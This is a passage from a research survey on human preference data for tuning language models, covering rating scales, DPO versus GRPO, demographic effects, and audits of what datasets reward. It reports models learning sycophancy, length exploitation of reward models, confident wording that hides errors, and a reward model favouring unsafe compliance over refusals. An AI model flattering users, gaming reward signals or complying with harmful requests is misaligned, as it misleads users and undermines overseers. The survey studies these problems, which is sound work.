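In the next two experiments, Ali and colleagues kept all the raters but processed their toxicity ratings in different ways. In one, they converted the original five-point ratings to three points (disagree, neutral, agree) or to two, dropping the neutral ratings. In the other, they kept the five-point scale and tried different ways of aggregating the ratings. The table gives the change in toxicity compared with the untuned models. The middle column is an estimate from the survey's design, because neither the paper nor its supplement gives the size of these training sets.

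| How the team processed the ratings | Toxicity ratings or combined scores available | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point scale, every rating kept | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Three-point scale, every rating kept | 5,475, with more ties | −0.225 |
| Two-point scale, neutral ratings dropped | Fewer than 5,475, with more ties | −0.198 |
| Five-point scale, average per response | Up to 1,761 | −0.229 |
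| Five-point scale, majority vote | Up to 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Five-point scale, first rater only | Up to 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Five-point scale, unanimous ratings only | About 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that the five-point scale was 22% more effective than the two-point scale, and that reducing feedback to binary choices wastes information. Their result supports the second claim only in a narrow sense. Raters never used a two-point scale. The researchers produced the two-point data by discarding part of the raters' answers, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have answered if they had been forced to choose.

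Converting the five-point ratings to coarser scales may have discarded many training pairs. Suppose that all five ratings are equally common and that two responses form a training pair whenever their ratings differ. Then 80% of possible pairs would be usable on the five-point scale, 64% on the three-point scale, and 32% on the two-point scale, which leaves out neutral ratings. The two-point models would have learned from 40% as many pairs as the five-point models. A fair test would give every model the same number of pairs.

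The difference between the five-point and three-point scales is even less certain. Ali and colleagues call it marginal but report a p-value of 0.0140, almost identical to the 0.0141 for the larger difference between the five-point and two-point scales, so one of these values may be a misprint.

The results on aggregation have a similar weakness. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority vote did and six times as much as keeping only unanimous ratings. The researchers take this as evidence that disagreement is informative and that majority voting suppresses minority views. But raters disagreed on about 85% of the pairs, so the unanimous dataset kept only around 15% of them, and this shortage of data alone may explain its poor result. The researchers acknowledge in the supplement that this method "results in fewer examples", but they did not train on an equally small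 random sample for comparison.

Averaging, like majority vote, leaves one score per response, and that score doesn't show whether the raters agreed. Yet averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating (−0.229 against −0.242), with about a third as many scores. If preserving disagreement were the main benefit, averaging should have done much worse.

Majority vote may have failed here for a simpler reason, which is that about three raters choosing among five ratings often produce no majority. If three raters chose independently and all ratings were equally common, they would all differ 48% of the time. Ali and colleagues broke ties at random, which would explain why majority vote (−0.158) did hardly better than using the first rater's answer (−0.146). In the earlier calculation with two options, a majority vote of three raters strengthened a shared 60% preference. With few raters and a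 five-point scale, voting can weaken a shared preference because random tie-breaking adds noise. It is therefore better to average such ratings than to take a vote.

### DPO and GRPO

The last experiment compared DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, the model writes several responses to a prompt, each response gets a score, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Ali and colleagues combined the toxicity and emotional-awareness ratings and trained models with each method.

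| Training method and labels | Change in toxicity | Change in emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, both qualities | −0.159 | +0.084 |
| GRPO, both qualities | −0.020 | +0.029 |
| DPO, toxicity only | −0.243 | +0.068 |
| DPO, emotional awareness only | About −0.146 | +0.083 |

DPO had about eight times as much effect as GRPO on toxicity and three times as much on emotional awareness. But GRPO needs scores for the new responses a model writes during training, and people had rated only the original 1,761 responses. The supplement explains how the team turned a human rating into a score, such as 0.8 for "disagree" on toxicity, but doesn't describe a reward model that could score new text. If every new response to a prompt received the same score, none would score above the average and the model would learn nothing from the ratings. Without knowing how the new responses were scored, readers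 can't rely much on this comparison to choose between the methods.

In the rows for single qualities, training on toxicity labels alone made the models almost as emotionally aware as training on emotional awareness labels. Training on emotional awareness labels alone also reduced toxicity considerably. Raters may have favored milder, more polite answers when judging both qualities. The models had no safety training, which left them plenty of room to become milder and more polite, so the effects could be smaller in an ordinary assistant.

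### How much demographics explain about individuals

A real difference between groups can be of little help in predicting one person's label. If 50% of women and 45% of men call a response toxic, guessing "not toxic" for everyone is right 52.5% of the time across equal numbers of men and women. Knowing a rater's gender doesn't improve that accuracy, because no other guess does better for either group. Even for the lynching conversation in DICES, knowing whether a rater was Black or White would raise accuracy only from 52% to 67%. A five-point difference may matter more in training, since strong optimisation can enlarge a small tendency that raters share.

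Homan and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in DICES ratings different factors explain. A statistical model with a separate effect for each rater and each conversation, but no demographics, explained 58.8% of it. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4%. Each rater's individual effect already includes whatever their background contributes, so the small increase does not measure how much demographics explain. The demographic and phase terms alone explained 28.1%. The share due to demographics must be smaller than that, because phase made the largest difference and the phases differed in their conversations and raters.

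Predicting individual labels is a more direct test. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) is named after the mistake of assuming that a group's average describes its members. In its experiments, a model that predicts how each rater will label toxic comments did not improve significantly when it was given components for the rater's demographic groups. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), examples of a rater's earlier ratings improved predictions on all four large datasets, while demographic details added very little on most of them.

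Current chatbots vary much less in their advice than people do. Taubenfeld and colleagues surveyed raters about a set of dilemmas and also put the dilemmas to 25 models, sampling 20 answers per dilemma from each. Where people split evenly, a model gave the same advice more than 90% of the time on average. Ten models from different families agreed with one another at least 83% of the time. The researchers had told the models to commit to one action, but repeated answers could still have varied. Either preference training on pooled labels or the text that models learn from beforehand could produce this uniformity, and the study was not designed to separate the two.

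A single model serves people with different tastes worse when they prefer opposite qualities than when they give different weight to the same ones. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, studied both kinds of difference using ratings of faces, artworks, photographs and jokes from about 20,000 people. A model could learn a person's taste from 10 to 20 judgements and predict their ratings of things they had not seen, and what it learned did not encode their self-reported demographics. For faces, people mostly liked the same qualities but weighted them more or less heavily, so the average still reflected which qualities they liked. For artworks, 28% of raters had the opposite preference from the population between abstract and figurative work, so a score learned from everyone's ratings would reward the kind they liked less. That group was much smaller when a different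 set of raters judged the same artworks.

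## Statistical audits of what preference datasets reward

Many preference datasets come with little information about the raters, which rules out comparisons between groups of raters. An auditor can still check the labels for patterns, for example whether responses with bulleted lists win more often than those without. Early audits tested features that researchers picked in advance, while later ones use language models to find the features.

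### Length, assertiveness and agreement

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) counted how often the longer response was the preferred one in three datasets, then trained a reward model on each dataset and used it for RLHF. WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of technical answers from the Stack Exchange forums, where the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD has 40,000 pairs written by a language model, which received instructions such as "generate unhelpful outputs" for the rejected response.

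| Dataset | Longer response preferred | Correlation between reward score and length | Share of reward gain unrelated to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 27% |

WebGPT's labels showed the weakest preference for longer responses, yet its reward model's scores correlated most strongly with length. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the scores during training. In most pairs, the reward model gave the two responses nearly equal scores, which suggests that it learned little from them. When the scores differed clearly, the model mostly favoured the longer response, including in the pairs it got most badly wrong. Favouring the longer response is an easy rule to learn, and it reduces the loss even if it is right only slightly more often than chance.

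RLHF lengthened the average WebGPT answer from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) and raised its reward score by 0.82. Among answers of similar length, the score rose by only 0.02, though this comparison rests on limited data because few answers from before and after tuning had similar lengths. In a run with a stronger drift penalty, which kept answers shorter, still only 15% of the reward gain was unrelated to length.

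The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length. On WebGPT, model raters preferred the resulting answers to those of the untuned model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the standard reward model. Results on the other two datasets were equally close. Any preference the model raters have for length can't fully explain this, because picking the longest of eight untuned answers produced longer text than training with the formula did (141 tokens against 118), yet won only 48% of the time. Training with the formula evidently changed more than length, perhaps because the drift penalty discouraged repetition.

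Removing the length bias from the labels had mixed results. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often. The WebGPT reward model's accuracy then fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing, though it also had less data to learn from. On Stack, a model tuned with the balanced labels wrote shorter answers than the untuned model, and model raters preferred its answers to the standard version's 57% of the time. Stack's labels therefore contained other preferences that a reward model could learn once length no longer predicted which response won.

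Confident wording can hide errors from raters. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers flagged errors in the responses, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers flagged a factual error | Researchers flagged a factual error |
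|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The error rate for each style is based on roughly 50 to 60 responses, which gives it a margin of error of about ten points, but chance can't explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

Other crowdworkers scored the responses for quality or assertiveness, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues note that assertiveness may raise quality scores, or good responses may simply sound more assertive. In a separate set of 900 responses, refusing a reasonable request lowered quality scores more than any other type of error, and much more than factual errors did.

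Some crowdworkers checked a list of errors before giving an overall score, and others scored without seeing the list. The first group's scores followed the listed errors more closely. This suggests that guidelines can change what labels reward, though people who have just marked an error may also want their overall score to look consistent with it.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) applied logistic regression to the helpfulness labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset. This method estimates how much each feature of a response changes its odds of being preferred when the other features stay fixed. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of labels that were not used to fit it, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Responses that matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences had better odds, and this was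 consistently one of the most predictive features. Truthful responses also had better odds, so the two preferences conflict when a user is wrong.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied three datasets and found that agreeable responses often had their biggest leads where the user deserved agreement. They conclude that preference data can create pressure to agree in some cases without teaching models to flatter users in every case.

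### Finding features automatically

Movva and colleagues designed *What's In My Human Feedback?* to find the features raters prefer without choosing candidates in advance. An audit that measures only length, for example, can't reveal that raters like jokes. They applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems.

The method first turns each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then subtracts response B's list from response A's to capture how the two differ. People can't interpret the result directly, because no single number in it corresponds to a recognisable idea.

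A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a short summary, makes the differences readable. Here the summary has 32 slots, called features, and only about four are non-zero for a typical pair. This limit pushes the network to use each feature for one recurring kind of difference. A feature's value is positive when response A has more of that feature, negative when B has more, and zero when the feature doesn't distinguish them. If A refuses a request and B answers it with a bulleted list, the summary might have a positive value for refusal, a negative value for lists, and zeros almost everywhere else.

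A language model then writes a short description of each feature, such as "uses emojis", based on how the responses differ in five pairs with high values for that feature. A second model receives only the description and marks which response fits it better in each of 300 other pairs. Movva and colleagues keep a feature only if these marks correlate significantly with its values.

None of this uses the labels, so a developer could find out which preferences a dataset is able to measure before paying any raters. The final step finds the preferences that raters expressed. For each feature, Movva and colleagues fit a logistic regression:

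P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b × feature + c × length difference)))

Fitting sets a, b and c to the values that best match the labels. If b is positive, responses with more of the feature tend to win. Features such as lists and headings often appear in long responses, so without the length term, a preference for length could look like a preference for lists.

The method reports each result as a change in win rate, which is the predicted chance that response A wins when A has the feature minus the chance that A wins when B has it, with the difference in length held fixed. Because the order of the responses is random, a change of −31 points means that a response with the feature wins about 34.5% of the time and the other response wins about 65.5%.

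To test how much the features capture, the researchers used them to predict labels and compared the results with those of a reward model trained on the full text. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a method gives a higher prediction to a randomly chosen pair that response A won than to one that it lost. Guessing scores 0.5. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's gain over guessing, but the figure was 93% for LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and only 30% for HH-RLHF. The features therefore miss most of what a reward model learns from HH-RLHF.

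### What raters rewarded

The table gives some of the larger effects and a few that conflict between datasets. The Reddit data treats upvotes on comments as labels.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate content | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
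| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Uses paragraphs instead of lists | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

PRISM's raters disliked both evasive and one-sided answers, and gave higher scores to responses that discussed a controversial subject in a neutral tone. The penalty for uncertainty in HH-RLHF is consistent with the confident mistakes that Bai and colleagues found in their reward model. A model trained on such labels could learn to sound certain whether or not it knows the answer.

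The strongest preference in the Community Alignment dataset was for lists over paragraphs, and it also varied the most from person to person. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the raters preferred paragraphs.

### Flipping 1,000 labels

LMArena's penalty for refusals doesn't just reflect objections to refusing harmless requests, which could be reasonable. Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the highest values for the refusal feature. In most of them, one response refused a toxic request and the other complied, often with unsafe content, and users overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. The penalty for avoiding sexual content remained even after the researchers removed every pair that contained an explicit refusal, so it didn't come only from annoyance at refusals.

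The researchers then reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs, so that the refusal became the chosen response, and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the edited data. On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a test where guessing scores 25%, accuracy rose from 8.9% with the original labels to 46.2% with 1,000 reversed. Accuracy on other subjects, including maths and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error.

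The starting score of 8.9% is far below chance, so the reward model had learned from the original labels to favour unsafe answers. A small, targeted edit removed much of that bias, but the model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. Movva and colleagues did not tune a language model with the reward model, so the experiment doesn't show how much safer a chatbot would become or whether it would start refusing harmless requests.

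The same edit changed the site's ranking of chatbots. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A 112-point gain turns an even match into one the model would win about 66% of the time.

### When an association misleads

The 34-point penalty for sustainability in Community Alignment may reflect raters rejecting answers that missed the point of the question. When a user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, the rejected response recommended renting or buying second-hand for environmental reasons. When a beginner asked how to build a website, the rejected response started with the environmental impact of web hosting. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the raters described their politics as centrist or left-leaning.

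Irrelevant advice of this kind was common because the dataset's creators had instructed a model to write responses with diverse values. A reward model might learn to penalize only unrequested environmental advice, or it might learn to penalize any mention of the environment, which would harm answers to someone who asks how to cut a home's carbon emissions. Movva and colleagues warned of this risk but did not test for it.

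Irrelevance may not explain the whole penalty, since the size of the penalty differed significantly with raters' politics and country. To separate irrelevance from rater bias, an auditor could estimate the penalty again on prompts about the environment, where sustainability is relevant. If the penalty disappeared there, irrelevance would be the likely cause, and developers could protect the reward model by adding more of these prompts.

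### Conflicts between datasets

Developers often combine several preference datasets, whose raters may have opposite preferences. To compare datasets, Movva and colleagues had a language model mark the same features in 10,000 pairs from each. Flippant jokes raised a response's win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped on LMArena but had the largest negative effect of the features compared in PRISM. A critical stance that stressed harms helped on Reddit and hurt in Community Alignment.

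Preference datasets also conflict on safety. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University, fulfilling a harmful request lowered a response's win rate by 34 points. In the preference data for Tulu 3, an open model, fulfilling a request that breaks content guidelines raised the win rate by 10 points.

Suppose a developer mixes equal numbers of relevant pairs from LMArena and HH-RLHF. A refusal wins in about 34.5% of the LMArena pairs and about 57% of the HH-RLHF pairs, so it wins in about 46% of the mixture. If the reward model can't distinguish the two kinds of pair, it will learn a slight preference against refusing, which matches neither group of raters. Changing the proportions could reverse that preference without any change in the raters' opinions. In practice, a reward model may learn different rules for different prompts, because refusals in LMArena often concern sexual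 content and those in HH-RLHF concern violence and crime.

### Testing labels against written principles

The audits described so far identify whatever predicts the labels. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) instead measured how labels relate to a fixed set of principles. They use "discretion" to mean raters' freedom to decide which response is better, by analogy with judges, who must interpret general laws in particular cases.

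The team took 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that gathered principles for chatbots from the public. They include being helpful, avoiding racism and sexism, protecting free speech and not acting as if giving official professional advice. For each pair of responses and each principle, OpenAI's GPT-4o decided which response fitted the principle better, or that neither clearly did. Every pair then falls into one of three groups:

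- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours a response, and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** at least one principle favours each response.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either response.

For example, if a user needs emergency help, replying "911" is better than telling them to call the emergency number, and no principle favours the vaguer reply. If the choice is between recommending an aspirin and a doctor, helpfulness may conflict with a principle of referring people to experts.

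The principles conflicted in 15 to 20% of the pairs in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and in PKU-SafeRLHF. Where there was a consensus among the principles, HH-RLHF's raters went against it 28.9% of the time and PKU's raters 14.4% of the time. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary. A rater who flipped a coin would go against the consensus half the time, so HH-RLHF's raters would reach 28.9% if they followed the principles in 42% of these pairs and flipped a coin in the rest.

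"Arbitrary" may be too strong, however. HH-RLHF's raters never saw these principles, since Anthropic had let them interpret harmlessness for themselves, and they may have had good reasons that the list leaves out. A consensus can also rest on a single principle when neither response is better under the other 20, so a rater could count as arbitrary for choosing a warmer response that sounded slightly too human. Some of the 28.9% may also be GPT-4o's errors.

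To find which principles raters put first, Buyl and colleagues counted how often each principle won when it conflicted with another, then gave every principle a priority score. The calculation has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, with principles in place of responses. In HH-RLHF, rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty scored highest. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech scored lowest, as one would expect in data about harm.

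The researchers also trained reward models on each dataset and used them to tune two language models, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. To compare priorities, they measured the distance between two rankings as the share of principle pairs that the rankings put in opposite order. Identical rankings have a distance of 0%, and unrelated rankings average about 50%.

| Who or what chose | Against consensus, HH-RLHF | Against consensus, PKU | Distance from raters' priorities, HH-RLHF | Distance from raters' priorities, PKU |
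|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 28.9% | 14.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral reward model | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama before RLHF | 66.1% | 48.2% | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral before RLHF | 8.0% | 58.7% | 39.1% | 42.3% |
| Mistral after RLHF | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |

The reward models copied the raters' priorities fairly well. On HH-RLHF, they went against the consensus less often than the raters did, probably because training on many labels averaged out some random errors. About 22% of the models' choices still went against the consensus, which suggests that some of the raters' departures from the principles were systematic.

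The language models were no closer to the raters' priorities after tuning than before. Buyl and colleagues take this as a sign that RLHF may not transfer those priorities from the reward model to the language model. But they tested the language models by asking which of two responses was better, whereas RLHF trains a model to write responses. A model could learn to write responses that fit the raters' priorities and still be poor at judging between responses.

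The figures cast doubt on the test. Llama went against the HH-RLHF consensus about two-thirds of the time, which is worse than chance, and Mistral's rate was about 8% on one dataset and 59% on the other before any tuning. A problem with the question format could produce such erratic results. A better test would have the models write answers before and after tuning, then check which principles the answers favoured when principles conflicted.

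### Other ways to audit a dataset

Inverse Constitutional AI, by Findeis and colleagues, also looks for preferences without a prior list. It shows a language model individual pairs with their labels and prompts it for principles that could explain each choice, then groups similar principles and tests which ones predict the labels. Movva and colleagues tested their method against Inverse Constitutional AI, taking each method's top ten results on each of five datasets. They found that 43 of their 50 features significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 principles from Inverse Constitutional AI.

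Their method also found more specific preferences than Inverse Constitutional AI, which missed LMArena users' preference for unsafe answers and for formatting and instead produced broad principles about creativity and clarity. On PKU-SafeRLHF, however, eight of Inverse Constitutional AI's principles remained significant when the researchers tested the principles and features together, compared with four of their own features. The researchers ran the comparison themselves, so an independent repeat would be useful.

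*Feedback Forensics* is an online tool built on Inverse Constitutional AI. For a given objective, such as preferring responses in list format, a model picks the response that fits it better, and the tool checks how often that pick matches the original label. It reports relevance, the share of pairs to which the objective applies, and calculates an overall strength:

strength = 2 × (accuracy − 0.5) × relevance

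An objective that applies to 40% of pairs and predicts 70% of their labels has a strength of 0.16, while one that applies to 5% of pairs and predicts 95% of their labels has a strength of 0.045. A rare preference for dangerous answers could therefore rank below a common preference about style, so an auditor should check accuracy separately. The formula also doesn't adjust for length.

Value Imprint starts with a taxonomy of human values and, as Buyl and colleagues describe it, audits which of those values a preference dataset contains. A fixed taxonomy makes datasets easier to compare, but, like the 21 principles, it can't reveal a preference that nobody thought to include.

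Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, gave GPT-4o 18,319 comparisons from an earlier Chatbot Arena release and asked it why the rater might have preferred the chosen response. They grouped the answers and found that 21 categories covered more than 89% of the distinct reasons. The reasons included clarity in 48% of comparisons, thoroughness in 39% and accuracy in 29%.

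These are more flattering than the preferences Movva and colleagues found on the same site. The two teams used different releases and selected prompts differently, which may explain part of the difference. But a model that has to justify each choice also tends to give a respectable reason, and it may have called a response "thorough" when it was merely long. Vodrahalli and colleagues checked the reasons with 50 people, who picked GPT-4o's explanation from a list of options more than 70% of the time. However, those people had not made the original choices, so they were also guessing at the reasons.

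### Cause, mistakes and model judges

An audit of existing labels can't show why raters preferred one response to another. LMArena users may like headings and bold text, or the better chatbots may use more of them. Controlling for length doesn't rule out either explanation, because responses also differ in many other ways. An experimenter could add headings to an answer without changing its words and see whether raters chose it more often.

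The correlation between a feature and the labels is enough to predict what a model will learn, but a developer who wants to fix the data also needs to know its cause. If raters like headings for their own sake, new guidelines might help. If headings only accompany better answers, the developer needs pairs in which good answers have no headings.

Auditors can't always tell whether a label is a mistake or a preference. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored the pairs in four open preference datasets with a separate reward model, whose rankings matched only 70 to 80% of the labels. They treat many of the mismatched pairs as misordered. Some probably are, but the reward model has its own biases, and some pairs contain nearly identical responses that could reasonably be ranked either way.

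Statistics can identify a pair whose label may be unsafe, but a developer has to make a value judgment about whether to reverse it. One LMArena user asked for a fictional interview with a plane-crash survivor who hints that she ate the other passengers, and preferred the story to a refusal. Movva and colleagues list this choice among their examples of unsafe labels, but a novelist might call it a sensible preference for fiction over a needless refusal.

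Most of these audits also use language models as judges, and the judges' errors can be mistaken for facts about the raters. When Buyl and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a rater, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, largely because GPT-4o had also defined the consensus. Movva and colleagues had a model check whether their features matched the reasons that Community Alignment's raters had written down. The model found a match for 60.4% of the explanations, but it also found a match for 33.3% when given random features that did not apply to the response pair.

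## Missing prompts and missing response differences

An audit can find only the preferences that a dataset records. A preference goes unrecorded when no rated prompt raises the subject. HelpSteer3's raters, for example, skipped requests for medical and legal advice, so a model can't learn from their labels how to give it. This can also happen when the subject does come up but the two responses don't differ in the way that matters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, but both responses may be secular.

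### What fills a gap

Suppose a reward model scores responses on two features, warmth and religious content, and multiplies each by a weight. Training uses only the difference between two scores:

d = (warmth weight × difference in warmth) + (religion weight × difference in religious content)

If no pair differs in religious content, the last term is always zero. The loss is the same whether the religion weight is −5, 0 or 5, and more labels of the same kind won't change that. The weight keeps whatever value earlier training gave it. In a real reward model, though, features share millions of weights, so training on warmth can also shift the score for religious content.

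A few unrepresentative pairs can be worse than none. Suppose the religious responses are always 100 words longer than the secular ones and win 40% of the time. This win rate implies that religious content and extra length together lower the score by 0.41, but it doesn't determine how much each contributes. A reward model that penalised only religious content would fit the data as well as one that penalised only length, but the first model would also penalise short religious answers.

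If a preference dataset has no prompts about drug doses, a reward model trained on it may have to score answers about them with weights it learned from travel tips and coding questions.

### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley-Terry training finds the closest match to the raters' preferences that the reward model can represent, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the dataset. A pair that never appears has a weight of zero, and how well the reward model ranks such pairs depends on their margin and on the dataset's connectivity.

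The margin is the difference between the true scores of two responses. A pair that splits raters 60 to 40 has a margin of 0.41, and one that splits them 90 to 10 has a margin of 2.20. Pairs with large margins are easier to rank, because the reward model can make a bigger error without reversing the order.

Connectivity measures how tightly the training pairs constrain the scores of the responses that the reward model will meet later. Take any two scoring rules that the model could learn, and compare how far they disagree on the training pairs with how far they disagree on the test responses. Connectivity is the lowest value that this ratio can take:

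(average squared disagreement on training pairs) / (variance of the disagreement on test responses)

Suppose half the test responses to a prompt are religious and half are secular, but the dataset only compares religious responses with each other and secular responses with each other. Adding ten points to every religious response's score changes none of the score differences in training, but it could reverse every comparison between the two groups. Connectivity is therefore zero. If 1% of the training pairs compared a religious response with a secular one, connectivity could be at most 0.04. If pairs were drawn at random, half would be mixed in this way, and the upper limit would be 2.

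Pukdee and colleagues combine the two quantities in a guarantee, which assumes that the reward model is able to represent the true scores. For any positive number k,

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − (constant × complexity) / (k² × connectivity)

Complexity is higher for more flexible reward models and falls as the number of labels grows. Because k is squared, the error term is about 29 times smaller for a test set of 90:10 pairs than for one of 60:40 pairs.

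In experiments on artificial data, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but raising connectivity helped only when the margins were already large enough. The researchers also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, which covers general instructions. SHP's labels come from Reddit votes.

| Training dataset | Learned margin | Connectivity to the test set (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
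|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Pukdee and colleagues attribute the low scores of HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF to coverage, since both datasets concentrate on safety. That is plausible, but PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and did no worse. Raters are another possible cause, because many labels in these two datasets record which response was less harmful, whereas the test labels came from a general-purpose reward model. Relabeling all four training sets with that reward model would separate the two explanations.

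### Fresh responses from the current model

As tuning changes a model, a fixed dataset can stop covering the responses the model writes. On-policy training avoids this by having the current model write each new batch of responses for raters to compare. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains why this works better than training once on a fixed dataset.

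The number C measures coverage by comparing the current model with the target, the ideal tuned model. It is the largest ratio, across all features, of the variation in the target's responses to the variation in the current model's. If the target would give a religious answer half the time and the current model does so 1% of the time, C is at least 25. A high C means the current model rarely produces the contrasts raters need to see.

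To bring the model within a distance ε of the target, the number of labels needed is roughly:

- with a fixed dataset from the base policy, C / ε²
- with fresh responses, R² / ε² or C × ln(R / ε), whichever is larger

R is a limit on how far tuning can move the model. With C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, tuning needs about 100,000 labels with a fixed dataset and about 3,900 with fresh responses, ignoring constants and minor factors. Fresh responses require fewer labels because each batch moves the model a little towards the target, so the next batch contains more of the differences that still matter.

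The proof assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds and that the labels follow the true preferences. If the labels follow a biased rater's preferences instead, the model converges on those. Fresh responses also don't add the missing prompts, because the prompts come from the same source in every round.

In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested fresh responses at NVIDIA, using a large reward model in place of human raters. The table shows how often the reward model preferred the tuned model's answers to those of the model before tuning. Every column used the same training objective.

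| Model size | Fixed dataset | Fresh responses, scored by the judge | Fresh responses, scored by a reward model trained on the judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 70.2% | 78.6% | 57.3% |
| 70 billion parameters | 77.1% | 85.7% | 52.9% |

Fresh responses helped when the judge scored them directly, but most of the benefit of tuning disappeared when a reward model trained on a fixed set of the judge's labels scored them instead. The reward model's scores kept rising while the judge's fell. One likely reason is that tuning moved the language model towards responses that the fixed labels did not cover, which would mean that fresh responses also need new labels.

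### Real and synthetic prompts

Sun and colleagues also varied the prompts. One training set used real chatbot requests from the public collection LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the other used prompts written by a language model. The same 8-billion-parameter model wrote the responses to both, and the same judge labelled them, so a difference in the results can't be due to the raters or pretraining.

| Training prompts | Win rate on new LMSYS prompts | Win rate on AlpacaEval prompts |
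|---|---|---|
| Real (LMSYS) | 70.5% ± 1.2 | 71.6% ± 2.0 |
| Synthetic | 67.3% ± 1.0 | 73.3% ± 1.1 |

Real prompts did better on requests from the same source, while synthetic prompts did slightly better on AlpacaEval, a separate set of test instructions. Their lead on AlpacaEval is within the margin of error for win rates but clearer in the judge's average scores. Synthetic prompts can therefore be useful, as long as they resemble those the model will face.

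The choice of prompts mattered much less than tuning, which raised the win rate 17 to 23 points above 50%. Most of what the model learned carried over from one kind of prompt to another. But both prompt sets covered everyday requests, so the experiment provides little evidence about subjects that a dataset leaves out altogether.

### Twenty-one models with similar values

If a model almost never writes a certain kind of answer, drawing more samples from it will rarely produce one. Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve this, because Zhang and colleagues found that 21 leading models tend toward the same kinds of answers.

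The researchers first surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and picked one of four responses to each. The researchers had selected three of the responses to cover a range of values, one at each end and a balanced one in between. The fourth was a default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 model.

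The analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. A secular or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5, and a traditional or survival one 0. The main analysis excluded choices of the default answer.

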